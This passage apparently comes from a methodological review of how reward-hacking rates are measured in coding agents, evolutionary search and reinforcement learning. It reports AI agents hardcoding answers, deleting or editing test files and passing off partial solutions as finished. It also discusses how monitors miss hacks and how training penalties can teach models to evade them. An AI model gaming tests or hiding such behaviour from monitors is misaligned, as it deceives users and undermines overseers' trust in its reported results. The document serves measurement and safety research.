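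To look for gaming, the researchers used held-out tests, a check for changes to the test files, and five language models as judges. If any of these flagged a run, a person reviewed it.

### What counts as a case

Of the 154 problems, 145 had sound tests. Claude Code hardcoded answers on 3 of those 145, or 2.1%. On another 30 it wrote what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic solution, which handles many of the tests but doesn't solve the problem in general. For example, a program might try every possibility for small inputs and print 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually right. Including these solutions raises Claude Code's rate to 22.8%, or 33 problems, but raises Codex's only from 0.7% to 1.4%. Claude Code's rate is therefore three times Codex's when the definition of gaming covers only hardcoding, and about sixteen times when it also covers heuristic solutions.

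Gabor and colleagues classify heuristic solutions as misaligned but not as reward hacking, because a partial solution may be the best the agent could do. A programmer who hands over a partial solution and says it is partial hasn't gamed anything, but presenting the same code as finished is harder to excuse. The judges saw only the problem and the final solution file, so they couldn't know whether the agent had told the user that its solution was partial.

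Gemini CLI's reward hacking rate on the same 145 problems could be 4.1%, 0.7% or 0%, depending on the definition. It changed or deleted the test files on six problems. On five of these, it deleted the test script after its solution had passed, probably because its training had taught it to tidy up. On the sixth, it removed the time limit from the script after a failed attempt. Gabor and colleagues count only this one as reward hacking. All six solutions were correct, so none would count under a definition that requires a wrong solution.

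Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) use a definition of that kind in *Countdown-Code*. They give a model some numbers and ask it to combine them with arithmetic to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that states the puzzle and the file that checks the answer, so it can change the target or make the check always succeed. A run counts as reward hacking if it passes the check without solving the original puzzle. A program can verify the arithmetic, so nobody has to judge what the model was trying to do.

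Most realistic tasks are harder to classify. On a task with contest problems in the programming language Rust, agents often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist, and METR still counted these runs as reward hacking. It left another task, Restricted MLM, out of its count of o3's hacks. Models often used forbidden operations on that task, and METR couldn't tell whether they were breaking the rule to score better or had forgotten it.

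Definitions also differ on whether looking up an answer counts. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information it would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates. The 63% Cursor reported for Claude Opus 4.8 consists of retrieved solutions. EvilGenie could not have recorded such cases because its agents had no web search. A copied solution can also be general, and it would then pass any held-out test.

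### Which problems are in the test

The other nine problems in EvilGenie are ambiguous, meaning that their tests either accept only one of several valid answers or contradict the problem statement. Codex hardcoded answers on 4 of these 9 problems (44%) and on 1 of the 145 sound ones (0.7%). Its rate over all 154 problems is 3.2%, but it would be about 23% on a benchmark where half the problems were ambiguous.

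Claude Code hardcoded answers on 3 of the 9 ambiguous problems, fewer than Codex's 4, but it gamed the sound problems more often than Codex did. If these rates held elsewhere, Codex would have the higher overall rate on any benchmark with more than about 11% ambiguous problems. Nine problems are too few to establish this, though. The 95% confidence interval for Codex's 4 out of 9 runs from about 14% to 79%.

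Some of this hardcoding may not deserve to be called gaming. On one ambiguous problem the expected output is arbitrary, so an agent that solves the problem as written will almost certainly fail unless it copies the answer from the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, the altered tests pass only if the answer is wrong. Gabor and colleagues give rates of around 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4 on those tasks, which are also drawn from LiveCodeBench, against 44% and 33% on their own ambiguous problems. They suggest that models are more willing to hardcode a valid answer than a wrong one. The instructions may also explain part of the difference, since GPT-5's rate on the impossible tasks depended heavily on the prompt.

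The mix of tasks also complicates other comparisons. Gabor and colleagues compare Codex's 0.7% with METR's finding that GPT-5 reward hacked in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. They think METR's rate may be higher because its tasks are more complex. METR's 789 runs also combine HCAST and RE-Bench, so the 2.3%, like any overall rate for o3, depends on the share of runs from each.

The way a model chooses its words can also change its measured hacking rate. Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 sample solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which roughly 1.2% were hacks, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The resulting model hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most likely next word, but 85.0% of the time when it picked words at random according to their probabilities. A smaller model that learned to hack without the sample solutions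 had nearly the same rate in both settings, 60.7% and 60.0%.

### Which runs go in the denominator

Claude Code passed all the visible tests on 70 of the 145 sound problems. Seven of those 70 solutions (10%) were hardcoded or heuristic. Another 26 hardcoded or heuristic solutions failed a visible test. Leaving out the failed runs therefore removes about half of the denominator but more than three quarters of the hardcoded or heuristic solutions.

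The table shows rates that follow from the same 145 runs. Gabor and colleagues publish percentages, which convert to these whole numbers.

| What counts as a case | Denominator | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | All 145 runs | 3 | 2.1% |
| Hardcoded and passed the visible tests | 70 runs that passed the visible tests | 1 | 1.4% |
| Hardcoded or heuristic | All 145 runs | 33 | 22.8% |
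| Hardcoded or heuristic, and passed the visible tests | All 145 runs | 7 | 4.8% |
| Hardcoded or heuristic, and passed the visible tests | 70 runs that passed the visible tests | 7 | 10.0% |
| Passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test | All 145 runs | 6 | 4.1% |
| Passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test | 70 runs that passed the visible tests | 6 | 8.6% |

If specification gaming has to satisfy the literal objective, and that objective is to pass the visible tests, only seven of the 33 solutions qualify, and the other 26 are at most failed attempts at gaming.

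Khalifa and colleagues think the denominator should include only solutions that pass the visible tests, and they used this rule when they tested their trained models on ordinary programming problems. In their view, a solution that fails has neither solved the problem nor exploited the tests, so it isn't informative about reward hacking. If failures were counted, a model that failed every test would have a hacking rate of 0% and look honest. Similarly, in one of their own experiments, when they added a strict instruction against changing the tests during training, the hacking rate on the number puzzles fell below 20%, but the model also stopped solving the puzzles.

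Gabor and colleagues warn that a study that looks only at passing solutions will miss failed attempts to game. Claude Code hardcoded answers in three solutions to the sound problems, but covered only a few of the tests. Their table shows that two of the three failed the visible tests, while their text says that all three did, so such a study would have found at most one.

The right denominator depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone looking at a leaderboard wants the share of passes that are fake, so the 10% is the relevant figure. Someone deciding how closely to supervise an agent also needs to know about failed attempts at gaming, because the agent may succeed next time. Dividing by passing runs does not remove the influence of ability, although Khalifa and colleagues hope it does. If Claude Code had honestly solved 126 problems instead of 63 and still gamed seven, its rate would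 have fallen from 10% to 5.3%. A strong model can therefore look more honest than it is when the denominator is passing runs, and a weak model can look honest when it is all runs. Readers can calculate both rates if the evaluator publishes the number of passes and failures and how many of each were gamed.

The choice of denominator matters little when nearly every run passes. Khalifa and colleagues collected roughly 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, and 15,599 passed the check. Their 1.2% rate would hardly change if they divided by all the solutions instead of only those that passed.

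Whether an audit includes failed attempts matters much more on GSO, a benchmark in which agents have to make software run faster. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that about 30% of a model's solutions were hacks on average, and that 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the benchmark's correctness tests. An audit of only the passing solutions would have found about three fifths of the hacks. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* announces this kind of audit, with an AI judge examining every passing trial. That is enough to keep fake scores off a leaderboard, but it can't measure how often agents try to cheat.

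Sometimes a developer doesn't state the denominator. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 failed held-out tests 5% of the time on coding tasks prone to reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was a share of all tasks or of the tasks on which the model passed the visible tests. Their figure for the same model is about 4% with one denominator and 9% with the other, so Anthropic's result could be slightly higher or much lower than theirs. Anthropic's classifier also flagged 14% of runs, but it is unclear whether that includes heuristic solutions. With GPT-5 as the judge, EvilGenie reports 4.5% without heuristic solutions and 25.3% with them.

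### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Held-out tests were an unreliable detector in EvilGenie. Six of Claude Code's solutions to the sound problems passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, but two of the six were honest solutions that ran too slowly. Three heuristic solutions passed every held-out test because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly.

The AI judges did better. People confirmed 12 cases of reward hacking across all the problems that Codex and Claude Code attempted. As a judge, GPT-5 missed two of them and wrongly flagged three of the other 296 runs. Its sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) was 83%, and its specificity (the share of clean runs it does not flag) was 99%.

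If both are known, it is possible to estimate the true rate from the observed one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The runs that a detector flags are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

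true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. If it flags 2% of runs, the true rate is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01/0.79, or about 1.3%. If it flags 30%, the true rate is 0.29/0.79, or about 37%. The detector therefore overstates a low rate and understates a high one. When gaming is rare, even a few false alarms per hundred clean runs can outnumber the real cases, but as gaming becomes more common, missed cases come to outnumber false alarms. For this detector, the two errors cancel at a true rate of about 4.8%.

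Most detectors have more false alarms than this. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 agent transcripts labelled for reward hacking and other behaviours that can spoil an evaluation. METR used part of it to test AI monitors. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the clean runs, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the real cases.

Such a monitor can't measure a rate of 0.7% by itself. In 1,000 runs with seven hacks, it would find about six of them and raise about 50 false alarms. If it flagged only 2% of runs, the correction would give a negative rate, so the assumed specificity must be too low for those runs. The monitor is still useful for choosing which runs people should read, since they would review 56 transcripts instead of 1,000. If the reviewers reject every false alarm, the specificity of the whole procedure is 100%, and the correction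 only needs to divide the confirmed rate by the sensitivity.

The MALT labels don't give a base rate either. The collection contains 103 natural examples of reward hacking, or 0.9% of the transcripts, but METR says the frequency of its labels isn't meaningful because of how it selected the runs. It looked for hacks among runs with unusual scores or suspicious keywords, and added many runs in which it had told the model to misbehave. Nobody fully checked 8,229 of the transcripts that METR presumes to be clean. METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, or nearly 500 transcripts. Not all of these would be reward hacking, but they could include more hacks than the 103 that METR found.

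The correction also relies on good estimates of the detector's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a sample that people have labelled, and gives a confidence interval to report with the corrected rate. EvilGenie has only 12 confirmed cases. GPT-5 caught ten of them, or 83%, but with such a small sample the true sensitivity could be between about 52% and 98%. If its specificity is 99%, an observed rate of 30% could then correspond to a true rate anywhere from 30% to 57%. People also reviewed few of the runs that no detector had flagged, so the 12 cases may leave out hacks that got past every detector, and the real sensitivity may be lower than 83%.

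The correction can be almost useless when the detector is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. If that number is 0.1, a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the estimate by ten points.

An estimate of sensitivity may also not hold for other tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments. The AI judge's error rates came from comparisons that involved AI reviewers, and the study had to assume the same rates for comparisons between two human reviewers. Applying EvilGenie's error rates to agents working on large software projects requires a similar assumption that is probably false. Gabor and colleagues note that AI judges did substantially worse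 on *ImpossibleBench*'s large software tasks than on its short contest problems.

A measure of agreement can't replace these two error rates. Khalifa and colleagues compared their AI judge with human reviewers and reported Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two reviewers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The judge scored between 0.60 and 0.81, which is fairly good agreement but doesn't show whether it flagged too many solutions or too few.

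### Estimating the cases that nobody found

An evaluator with two detectors can use the overlap between the cases they flag to estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch another batch. If half of the later batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

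METR ran two detectors on the same set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). It checked runs with unusually high scores by hand and found three hacks. An AI monitor that read the transcripts found four. Two hacks were in both groups, so METR found five in total.

The monitor caught two of the three hacks that the search for high scores had found, so its sensitivity seems to be about two thirds. It found four hacks in total, so there were probably about 4/(2/3) = 6. The usual formula, which multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, also gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. Together the two detectors found five distinct hacks, so on this estimate there was one that neither found.

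This sample is too small to prove much. If the detectors had found one hack in common instead of two, the estimate would be 12. If they had found three in common, it would be 4, which would mean METR had seen every hack.

The method also assumes that the detectors work independently, so that a hack missed by one is no more likely than any other to be missed by the other. This is doubtful here, because both detectors easily find a blatant hack with an absurdly high score, while both may miss a subtle one with an ordinary score. If so, the detectors overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low. METR concludes only that it may have significantly underestimated the amount of reward hacking.

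A more thorough search raised METR's count of hacking attempts by o3. METR first looked only at RE-Bench runs with unusually high scores. It then read every o3 run in the three task families where it had found hacks, and found far more, because many attempts had failed and so had not scored highly.

METR couldn't do the same on HCAST, where scores have a maximum of 1 and an honest success can get the same score as a hacked one. Instead, it used an AI monitor and reviewed the runs that the monitor flagged. The gap between o3's rates on the two sets of tasks therefore comes partly from the difference in detection methods. If the monitor caught only half of the hacks on HCAST, the true rate there would be 1.4% instead of 0.7%, and the rate on RE-Bench would be about 21 times as high instead of 43 times. The monitor would have to miss nearly all of the hacks to account for the whole gap.

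### When the rate is zero

If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval when they have seen no cases, which they call the rule of three.

In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues found no reward hacking by Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas Anthropic had reported a rate of 1% for that model. If the EvilGenie result comes from one run on each of 145 problems, the true rate could be as high as 3/145, or 2.1%. A model that games 1% of such problems would have about a 23% chance of gaming none of the 145, so the two results don't conflict. Thaman's 0% for two Claude models would also be consistent with a true rate of up to 5% on a family of tasks with 60 observations.

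The rule assumes that the detector finds every case. If it finds only a fifth of them, the upper limit is five times as high, or about 10% for 145 runs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimated that AI judges checking the work of agents that handle customers' transactions catch about 20% of defects. In one set of conversations, the judge reported no defects, although some were present. The paper concludes that a rate near zero from such a judge gives no information about the true rate.

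Checking a few unflagged runs reveals little about how many hacks a detector missed. METR wrote a classifier to detect plans to hack in o3's private reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 chosen at random from the rest. The high-scoring cases did contain reasoning about reward hacking, so the classifier's strongest warnings were reliable. But even if all 10 random cases were clean, up to about 26% of the remaining queries could still have involved a hack. METR would have needed around 300 clean cases to lower that limit to 1%.

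### When training changes the detector's accuracy

A correction can also fail because the model has changed. METR warns that penalizing a model during training whenever a monitor catches it hacking may teach it to hack in ways the monitor can't detect.

Suppose a model games 30% of its runs and the monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, so it flags 24.7% of runs. After training with penalties, the model games 25% of its runs, but the monitor's sensitivity has fallen to 10%, so it flags 3.3%. A developer who corrected the flagged rate using the old sensitivity would estimate a true rate of about 3% instead of 25%.

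METR advises looking more carefully for reward hacking if blatant cases disappear. It also suggests using a monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring program, instead of penalizing the model.

Penalizing hacking during training can reduce it rather than just hide it. In the number puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, a model can hack only by changing a file, and a program that compares the files before and after always detects the change. When they penalized these changes during training, the model's hacking rate on other programming problems also fell, from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another. They measured those rates with a different detector, an AI judge, so the model had not just learned to avoid the file comparison. Few developers have a detector this reliable for realistic tasks.

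### How a rate loses its denominator

METR's rate of about 30% for o3 on RE-Bench has become less precise as others have repeated it. In 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in a blog post about benchmarks that agents can exploit that METR had found o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward hacking in "30%+ of evaluation runs".

METR's figures support this only for o3 on RE-Bench. METR had noticed similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet but gave no rate for that model, and said it hadn't measured how often reward hacking occurs across models overall.

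The newsletter article *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked. Here’s What Still Holds Up* compares rates for o3 that appear to come from two different METR measurements. Its default rate of 30.4% matches METR's rate for RE-Bench as a whole. Its rate of 70% to 95% after explicit instructions not to hack matches METR's experiment with different prompts on a single task, which counted plans to hack rather than completed hacks. The comparison suggests that the instructions made o3 hack at least twice as often, but the rate on that single task was already 80% without any added instruction.

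## Whether rates can be compared across evolution, reinforcement learning and language models

A rate of gaming may not mean the same thing for evolution, reinforcement learning and coding agents, because they produce different things. An evolutionary run scores many candidates and reports the best one. Reinforcement learning produces a trained policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. A coding agent is one trained model that people sample many times, and each sample is a new attempt.

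### Choosing a unit

Suppose researchers carry out 100 evolutionary runs of a million evaluations each, and the winner games the fitness function in 30 of them. The rate is 30% per run. If the researchers count one exploit for each of those 30 runs and divide by the total number of evaluations, the rate is 30 per hundred million, or 0.00003%. They could also count every candidate that carries an exploit, since offspring inherit it. If the exploit takes over the whole population halfway through each of the 30 runs, then half of the evaluations in those runs, or 15% of all evaluations, are of candidates that game the fitness function.

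The evolutionary rate per run and the rate for a coding agent that games 30 of 100 tasks both count results that a person receives, but they differ in how those results are selected. The evolutionary result is the best of a million candidates, while the agent's user often takes the first attempt. Selection can greatly increase the rate. If an agent games 1% of its attempts and the user runs it 100 times independently, the chance that at least one attempt is gamed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If gamed attempts always score highest, that is also the chance that a user who keeps only the top-scoring attempt receives a gamed result.

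Samples from one model also can't be counted as separate searches, as evolutionary runs can, because they all follow from a single training process. A thousand attempts provide a lot of evidence about that model but little about how often the training method produces models that game the specification. Measuring that rate for reinforcement learning takes many training runs, and the boat race counts as only one, however many laps the trained agent drove.

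METR points out that a model under evaluation receives no reward for its score, and takes cheating on its tasks as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, probably in similar environments. METR's rate for o3 therefore measures a learned tendency, not how often the model cheated during training. In an evolutionary run, the score being gamed also selects the candidates. For a coding agent, the closest equivalent to a rate from such a run would be the share of hacked attempts during training, which only the developer can count.

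### Opportunity, discovery and detection

Once the unit is fixed, the recorded rate is the product of three factors:

recorded rate = o × g × d

Here o is the share of units that contain an opportunity, g is the share of those in which the system finds and uses the exploit, and d is the share of the resulting cases that the detector catches. False alarms need a separate correction.

Two systems can have the same recorded rate for different reasons. The recorded rate is 5% for both if the first has o = 50%, g = 20% and d = 50%, and the second has o = 10%, g = 62.5% and d = 80%. The first system games 10% of its units and the second 6.25%, but the second is about three times as likely to use an exploit when there is one.

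Patching an environment lowers o and can also change the other factors. When Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop replicating in his test environment, he gave the test the same random inputs as the main population. Lehman and colleagues report that this helped but didn't end the gaming. The organisms began to perform only sometimes the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test by luck and then replicated faster. This exploit was probably harder to detect than the first, because an organism's later behaviour could no longer be predicted from one test.

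Much of the evolutionary evidence comes from environments that nobody had yet patched. In another of the stories, soft robots evolved to have very few cells because the simulator calculated the motion of such robots in larger time steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them out with enough force to carry the robot along. The researchers responded by changing the damping, the minimum size and the time steps. METR, by contrast, had tried its tasks on people and AI agents to make them robust to cheating before it measured o3's rate, so comparing the two would mix unpatched environments with ones that had already been tested and revised.

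The choice of task most obviously affects o, since a benchmark of impossible tasks sets it to 100%. It can also affect g. Most models exploited the text games of Roth and colleagues more often when the games were harder.

More search usually raises g. If each evaluation in the invented evolutionary runs had the same small chance of finding the exploit, runs ten times as long would end in gaming 97% of the time instead of 30%. Agents can also find more exploits when they explore for longer. Roth and colleagues had three models play the word game Wordle ten times in a row with memory of earlier games. The models often needed several games to find the hidden solution, and once they had used it, they almost always used it again. The rate per game therefore depends on how many games each model plays.

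Repair agents can search by revising a patch after each test result. *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), gives figures from an experiment with 449 repair tasks and tests written by a language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the first patches passed these tests, but 50 of those failed the benchmark's own withheld tests. After revision, 251 patches passed the model-written tests, but 64 of those failed the withheld tests. Revision therefore raised the number of passing patches by 22 and the number of those that failed the withheld tests by 14. With GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13.

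Researchers can measure opportunity and discovery separately when they can list the possible solutions. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* did this for SPR and a related repair system, Prophet, on 69 bugs. In most of the programs, wrong patches that passed every test were hundreds of times as common as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times. For PHP, which had far more tests, they were only tens of times as common. The basic search spaces contained a correct patch for 19 bugs. For 11 of those bugs, SPR, which ranks patches by hand-written rules, tried a correct patch before any wrong one that passed the tests. Prophet, which learned its ranking from successful human patches, did so for 15. Both systems had many opportunities to game the tests, but Prophet was less likely to do so because its ranking better reflected what a repair looks like.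 Language models are trained on much more human code than Prophet was, so they may have a similar advantage over random edits.

Detection can differ between systems even on the same tasks. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) checks this without running anything. Language models often reproduce a developer's fix exactly, and such a copy should pass the tests. On bugs where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had produced copies, an archive of results listed 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Any rate per passing patch would be distorted much more for GPT-4.

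### A theorem about opportunity

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that imperfect rewards almost always leave an opportunity for gaming in principle. They write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π. A proxy reward and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

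A proxy reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth more. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

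The second proxy fails if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, averages 0.5 on both measures. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

The theorem generalizes this. Among all policies that can act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Each reward therefore rises fastest in a fixed direction, and unless the two directions coincide, some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. The result also holds among nearly optimal policies alone. But if the robot has a finite list of policies, at least one non-constant proxy that differs from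 the true reward is always unhackable.

For reinforcement learning, this suggests that o is close to 100% whenever the reward is imperfect, if even the slightest opportunity counts. It gives no empirical base rate, because it doesn't show whether training will ever reach the bad policy or how much true reward would be lost. The definition is also symmetric, so it covers harmless cases where the proxy undervalues good behaviour, such as Skalse and colleagues' example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that developers have usually been able to avoid hacking in practice. For example, Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards, and the true reward fell for only five of them.

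*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. That definition would be hard to apply evenly across optimizers. An evolutionary search often starts from random candidates, so even an absurd exploit may beat the base. A language model is already competent before its last stage of training, so a much smaller failure could put it below its base.

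### Three answers

One answer is that no comparison is meaningful. The same 100 evolutionary runs gave rates of 30%, 15% and 0.00003%, and more data wouldn't show which of these to compare with an agent's rate. The tasks don't come from a common population either. Wu and colleagues reviewed 39 sources on whether software patches are correct and declined to combine their rates, although all the sources concern the same kind of product. In one study, two test generators together exposed 51 of 189 patches as faulty, but the 189 included correct patches. In another, generated tests exposed 274 of 381 patches, all of which had already been labelled wrong. If rates within one field can't be combined, rates from evolved robots, video games and coding agents are unlikely to be comparable.

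This objection to comparing published figures is convincing, but it doesn't rule out a new study that fixes the unit in advance, for example as the one result each system returns per task.

A more moderate answer is that only rankings and qualitative comparisons make sense. Evolved creatures and an agent trained by reinforcement learning both learned to grow tall and fall over, which is informative even if nobody knows how often either happened. Systems can also sometimes be ranked with certainty when their exact rates are unknown. Nafis shows this for repair systems that each choose one patch per bug, where some patches are unchecked and so have no label. He calculates the difference between two systems' success rates under every possible combination of the missing labels. If the difference always has the same sign, the comparison is "decided". In an archive of patches for Java bugs, the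 existing labels decided 12 of 16 comparisons.

Even ranking two optimizers by rate requires a common unit. If one has the higher rate per run and the other has the higher rate per evaluation, their ranking depends on which unit is used.

The most ambitious answer is that rates can be compared within a matched domain. If two optimizers work on the same tasks, with the same tests and the same rule for judging cases, o and d should be nearly equal, and most of the remaining difference in rates comes from g. The comparison would apply only to that domain.

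### Software repair as a test

Software repair is the best place to try this, because evolved patches and agents' patches both have to pass tests, and people can check either kind for correctness. The audit by Qi and colleagues covers the evolved patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined three agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agents produced 877 plausible patches (ones that passed the benchmark's tests), at most one per agent and task.

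The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed. They also had a language model write tests to find inputs where a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. These tests flagged 260 patches, 45 of which had already failed the developers' tests. Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of the flagged patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

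If the share of clearly incorrect patches holds for all 260, adding the 23 failures that the new tests had not flagged gives about 97 wrong patches. If all undecided patches were also wrong, the total would be about 270. Both totals assume that patches with no detected problem are correct. The table compares these figures with GenProg's, using two denominators. The three agents made 1,500 attempts in total.

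| | GenProg | Agents, undecided patches counted as correct | Agents, undecided patches counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches as a share of plausible patches | 95% | 11% | 31% |
| Tasks with only wrong plausible patches, as a share of tasks attempted | 15% | 6% | 18% |

GenProg's rate of wrong patches per plausible patch is much higher than the agents', even if every undecided patch is counted as wrong. Which rate is higher per task attempted depends on how many of the undecided patches were wrong, because GenProg rarely produced a plausible patch and so had fewer chances to be wrong. This comparison is better than any between the catalogs, but it shows only which rate is higher, and only per plausible patch.

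Even that order may not reflect a difference between evolution and language models. The bugs GenProg was tested on came from different programs than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the strength of the tests also differs. GenProg could only delete or copy code, whereas an agent can write new code. The agents' language models may have been trained on some of the developers' fixes, which was impossible for GenProg. GenProg could also return several patches for the same bug.

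The systems differ most in how they used the tests. GenProg searched for patches that passed the same tests that later judged them, so a wrong patch that passed was a case of specification gaming. SWE-bench Verified withholds the deciding tests from the agents, so a wrong patch that passes may just be a mistake that the tests missed.

Tests that an agent writes for itself are closer to GenProg's situation. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) counted patches that passed the agent's own test for the bug but failed the benchmark's tests. The rate was 17% to 26% for SWE-agent, which lets the model explore and edit the code freely, and 4% to 5% for Agentless, which takes it through fixed stages. Both used the same two language models, so changing the procedure around a model can change the rate about as much as one might expect changing the optimizer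 to.

Some systems combine the two approaches. *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair* (2026) describes EvolRepair, which evolves a population of patches that a language model proposes and combines. Its developers tested it on 326 faulty programs against other methods based on language models, including one that revises patches through conversation. They left out agents because planning and tool use would have obscured the effect of the search. A comparison like this, with the same language model throughout, could isolate the effect of evolution much better than comparing GenProg with a modern agent.

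### Evolution and reinforcement learning on the same model

Software repair gives no separate rate for reinforcement learning, which is used there only to train the agents' language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with evolution directly in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers, using either an evolution strategy or GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The reward increased as an answer's length got closer to that of a known short answer, whether or not the answer was right.

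The evolution strategy makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to their parameters, scores them, and moves the model towards the copies that did best. GRPO samples several answers from one model and makes the better ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. GRPO sometimes produced a model that answered with short strings of meaningless symbols when the penalty was small or absent. Qiu and colleagues used no penalty with the evolution strategy and saw no hacking from it.

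This study solves the problem of units because both methods produce a trained model and were given the same starting point and reward. But it tested only one simple reward, with four runs per setting, and it reports that hacking happened "sometimes" without giving a rate. Even if the evolution strategy produced no hacks in the eight runs of its two reported settings, its true rate could still be as high as 31%.

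Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies are less prone to gaming because they reward a whole neighbourhood of models, and a hack that works for one model may fail for its neighbours. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for their broader account of why the methods differ. Agents trained with evolution strategies discovered the Q\*bert exploits, so the method doesn't prevent gaming in general. The result also may not extend to algorithms that breed separate candidates, such as GenProg.

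### A study that would allow a comparison

A better study would start with a random sample of tasks from a defined population, such as all bugs fixed in certain open-source projects after the language models' training data ended. Picking bugs because an earlier system had gamed them would make the sample unrepresentative. Every system would work on the same tasks and see the same tests.

The study could separate the effect of the optimizer from the effect of its knowledge of code by comparing four systems: evolution with random edits, evolution with edits proposed by a language model, the same language model revising one patch at a time, and that model after reinforcement learning on other repair tasks. The fourth system would need several training runs, because a single run could produce an unusually high or low rate of gaming.

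Each system would have an equal search budget, and the simplest is the same number of test executions per task. A language model would still use far more computing power per patch than a random edit does, so the researchers should also report how much computing each system used. They would also need the same stopping rule for every system. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* reports that each search stopped at the first patch that passed the tests, and that a longer search might have found a correct one.

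The researchers would log every run and every candidate, including failures, so that readers could calculate a rate with the denominator they need. A case would be a delivered patch that passes all visible tests but doesn't make the change requested in the bug report. The researchers would separately label patches that check for particular test inputs, remove the faulty feature or alter the tests, because other wrong patches may simply be mistakes.

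Reviewers would judge the patches without knowing which system had made them. They might guess in some cases, since random edits can look odd, but removing comments and standardizing the layout would make guessing harder. Several people should review each patch. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches and all five agreed on only 118. The new study should therefore keep "undecided" as a possible verdict. Mixing in fixes by the software's own developers and some patches known to be wrong would show how often reviewers make mistakes.

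Held-out tests could reduce the reviewers' work, but they have to stay hidden until the search is over, because access to them would change which patches a system finds. Held-out tests can also reject valid patches. When researchers wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, they found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required a particular behaviour of the developers' fix. Nine automatic checkers that Wu and colleagues discuss became less accurate on patches from a different repair system, so the study would need to estimate a checker's error rates separately for each optimizer.

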